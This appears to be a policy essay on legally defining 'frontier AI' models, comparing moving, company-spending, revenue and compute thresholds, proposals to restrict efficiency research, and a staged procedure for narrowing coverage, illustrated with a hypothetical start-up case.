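A definition can also be written to adjust automatically as AI advances. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has a similar definition, covering models that outperform all others in wide use for at least 12 months. A rule like the one considered earlier, which covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, also adjusts automatically.

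A moving definition is attractive because it keeps the category small even if officials do nothing. Third Way, which favours one based on capability, listed only seven frontier models in May 2026. The federal definition that Maldonado proposes would also move, through regular updates. A definition based on performance covers a model that performs near the top, however little compute it took.

A model can drop out of the definition while remaining just as dangerous. Suppose a model released in January 2027 is the first that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and rivals overtake it within weeks. By the spring of 2028 it is more than a year behind the best, so its developer's duties end. A small company that builds a new model with the same ability that summer never has any duties. By then, better methods and cheaper chips would have let many more organisations build such a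 model, so the law would stop covering the ability just as it became common.

Brundage and colleagues note that the size of the category also depends on the speed of progress. If the leading model gained 15 points on some index in the past year, every model within 15 points of it counts as frontier. If it gained only 2 points, a model 3 points behind is exempt, even though it is almost as capable as the leader.

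*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes another variant, in which a law covers models that officials don't yet understand and stops covering them as they become familiar. US chemicals law works partly like this, because a company needs clearance to make a substance that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of existing chemicals. But familiar things can be dangerous. When the law passed in 1976, tens of thousands of chemicals already in use went onto the list without review, including asbestos. The agency did not manage to ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024.

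A moving threshold is safer for deciding when a law starts to cover a model than for deciding when it stops. A law could cover any model less than a year behind the best, and keep covering it until a test showed that it lacked certain dangerous abilities. Much of the narrowing would then no longer be automatic, because somebody would have to run the test.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

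Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the definition on the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

A law about individual models can easily miss much of what could go wrong at an AI company, because many of the risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. The company might also use a powerful model internally, or run hundreds of small models together as a team.

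A spending test also avoids awkward questions about what to count, such as whether to include work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or whether training ever ends for a model that keeps learning after release. Different states could answer these questions differently, and developers would favour whichever answer kept them under the threshold. Ball made the related argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier.

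If a law covered companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI, large developers could not escape it by training models more efficiently. Anthropic spends far more than that, so the law would apply to it whether its next model took 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but American banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating linked firms as one. A split would also be hard to hide because so few firms are involved.

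Small, efficient developers do escape the $1 billion threshold. A training run of 10^26 FLOP will cost about $31 million in 2029, according to the projection cited earlier. A firm with an AI budget of $300 million could in principle pay for nine such runs that year and stay well below the threshold. A start-up that distilled a dangerous model for $5 million would be even further below it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, company-based rules would still be necessary but might not be adequate. They don't have "any very good answer" for the remaining risk. Strict limits on who may possess capable models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They are more confident about investing heavily in defences, such as making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

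In *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds*, the venture capital firm a16z argues for a revenue test because small teams now build costly models, so a threshold based on compute or training cost doesn't separate small firms from large ones. The observation is correct, although a16z invests in start-ups that would benefit from such a test. But a revenue test used alone has the same flaw here as in California's law, because sales are a poor guide to danger.

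A revenue threshold can also cover the wrong companies. Bommasani and colleagues warn that company-level thresholds may catch huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version mostly avoids this by counting only spending on general-purpose AI, although accountants could then disagree over which salaries to count. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, said in a 2025 comment that compute thresholds combined with other measures were better for now than company-level thresholds.

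The two approaches miss different things, so a legislature could join them with "or". The law would then apply to every large developer, and to any small developer whose model used a lot of compute or scored highly.

### Can the law reach efficiency itself?

All of these designs wait for an efficient model to appear. Some proposals deal instead with the research that makes models efficient.

The milder kind would have companies report how they use their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, for how long and on what data. The company would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, research that improves capabilities and other research, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In one of the paper's hypothetical disclosures,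 capabilities research uses 64% of the company's compute.

The records Dean and Larsen want for verifying an industry slowdown would also help a regulator that had narrowed its definition. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments, finds a much better method and trains its final model with only 9 × 10^24. The model is below the EU's threshold, but the company has used almost 10^26 FLOP in total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if developers may count only the complete training run, and leave out repeated work and abandoned versions, they can hide much of their development process from regulators.

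However, adding the compute used in experiments to the model's own total would be a mistake. Failed experiments don't make any model more capable, so the total would be an even cruder proxy for danger than the one regulators use now. Research compute makes more sense as a measure of the company. A company-based definition could include it alongside spending, or officials could treat it as a warning that a developer was likely to produce an efficient model.

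Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, and that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures. A narrowing law could work with less reliable numbers, since its regulator needs a warning rather than proof that a company has kept a promise.

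The stronger proposals would forbid some research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty to postpone AI that is substantially better than people at all mental tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes such a system could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and have inspectors approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research into better AI chips, ways of training outside monitored sites, and methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI.

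The research limits are needed because efficiency gains weaken any fixed compute threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in a little over four years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^24 FLOP by using less than 10^22 FLOP, in a training run that nobody would monitor. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor people's home computers. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

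Enforcement would be very difficult. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, and Scher calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

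But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers who want to advance frontier AI eventually need more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to find. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI systems that review a company's code, and inspectors who look for unfamiliar methods in large training runs. Some of these are not ready to use, and Scher is still unsure how well verification would work.

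Limits on research also threaten free inquiry. The draft treaty would stop people from doing, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues point to an American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether that law is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research is mostly code and mathematics, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

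The treaty could also restrict too much research. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train may do the same for a model that reads X-rays. The draft exempts research on specific applications and restricts only work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, but officials would have to predict an idea's effects before anyone had tried it. That is harder than measuring a finished model, which they can't yet do well. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research.

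Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think the ones in their treaty are necessary because the alternative is worse. They add that a private company with superintelligent AI would threaten freedom more than their treaty would. Someone who shares their view of the danger could reasonably accept that argument. But if a legislature only wants to stop a reporting law from covering too much, banning research would be far too extreme a measure, while asking the largest developers to report their research compute would be proportionate.

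### A procedure for narrowing

Whichever definition a legislature chooses, officials can make mistakes less costly by narrowing it in stages:

1. Officials validate a test before relying on it. They try it on models whose abilities they already know from incidents or long study, have a second team repeat the work, and publish the error rates and the cut-off score.
2. They suspend the heavy duties for models below the cut-off for a trial period of one year. Developers still register, report incidents and retest after any major change.
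3. Before the trial starts, officials publish a list of triggers, or events that would bring the duties back. An exempt model might score above the cut-off or take part in a serious incident, or a new method might sharply reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability.
4. If a trigger occurs, officials can restore the duties within 14 days. Making an exemption permanent takes six months, with public comment and published reasons.

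Exempting a model should take longer than bringing one back under the definition, because a wrong exemption can be harder to undo. If complying with the heavy duties costs $2 million a year, covering a harmless model for six months too long wastes $1 million. If officials leave a dangerous model exempt for six months, its developer may release it openly, and nobody can recall the copies.

American agencies can already use the good-cause exception to issue rules quickly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cites an October 2023 rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait. But a White House review typically adds several months to an important rule. Congress could avoid that delay, and arguments over whether each case is an emergency, by writing the 14-day procedure into the statute.

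If a definition can be widened quickly but narrowed only slowly, the law could cover more models each year. Suppose officials restore duties for ten models after each of two scares a year, and complete one narrowing a year that releases ten. The law then covers ten more models every year, even if all the scares were unfounded. Officials have reason to let this happen, since the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely for rules that kept a product from being built.

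Automatic expiry can balance this. A 14-day emergency order could lapse after six months unless officials had justified it through the ordinary procedure by then. The register and the permanent duties would remain even if it lapsed.

American drug law has a similar arrangement, with mixed results. The Drug Enforcement Administration can put a new drug under the strictest controls for two years, plus one more if necessary, while officials gather evidence. In February 2018 it did this to a class of chemical relatives of fentanyl, including many that nobody had tested. Congress repeatedly extended the controls and made them permanent in 2025. An expiry date forces a decision, but frightened legislators may decide to keep everything. The statute should therefore require separate evidence for each model that officials want to keep covering.

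### One hundred models and a cheap newcomer

Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator's register lists 100 of them. For each model, the developer must file the $50,000 reports and meet the $2 million heavy duties, so compliance costs $205 million a year in total.

Thirty of the models took more than 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator leaves their duties unchanged. It tests the other 70 for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, at $500,000 each, and six score above the cut-off. The regulator then raises the threshold for heavy duties to 10^26 FLOP, but keeps those duties for the six and lifts them for the remaining 64 on a trial basis. All 100 developers still report. The industry saves $128 million a year. The tests cost $35 million, so the net saving in the first year is $93 million.

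Seven months later, a start-up tells the regulator about a new model. Training it took only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $16 million of computing at the projected 2026 price, because the start-up had found a better training method. Developers on the register must give notice and submit test results 21 days before release. The model scores above the cut-off for biology, a published trigger for the heavy duties, so the regulator imposes them 14 days later, a week before the planned release. Without the advance notice, the order could have come after the model was public.

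The regulator then asks the developers of the 64 exempt models whether they have adopted the same method. Three have, and their retrained models now also exceed the cut-off. The order covers all four models for six months, at a cost of $1 million each, or $4 million in total. For a start-up that spent $16 million on training, $1 million is a lot, and the government might reasonably pay part of it.

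By the time the order lapses, a larger study has confirmed that the start-up's model and one of the others are dangerous. The regulator makes the duties permanent for those two. It can't show that the other two are dangerous, so they go back to reporting. The register now has 101 models, of which 38 have heavy duties.

Other ways of narrowing the definition would have treated the newcomer differently, as the table shows. The table also includes a later model that the start-up trains with only 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the start-up spends far less than $1 billion a year and that each model is no more than a year behind the best model when it appears.

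| Rule after narrowing | Model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All duties start at 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Missed |
| Duties only for firms spending over $1 billion | Missed | Missed |
| Duties for models within a year of the best | Covered, then dropped | Covered, then dropped |
| Reporting from 10^25 FLOP | Seen | Missed |
| Reporting from 10^25 FLOP *or* a high benchmark score | Seen | Seen |

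Even the last rule works only if the start-up knows it has to run the benchmark and does so honestly. A three-person company that trains a model for $5 million may never have heard of the law. The regulator can partly make up for this by running the benchmark itself on any new model that attracts many users. It can test an openly released model without anyone's permission, but by then other people will have copies too.
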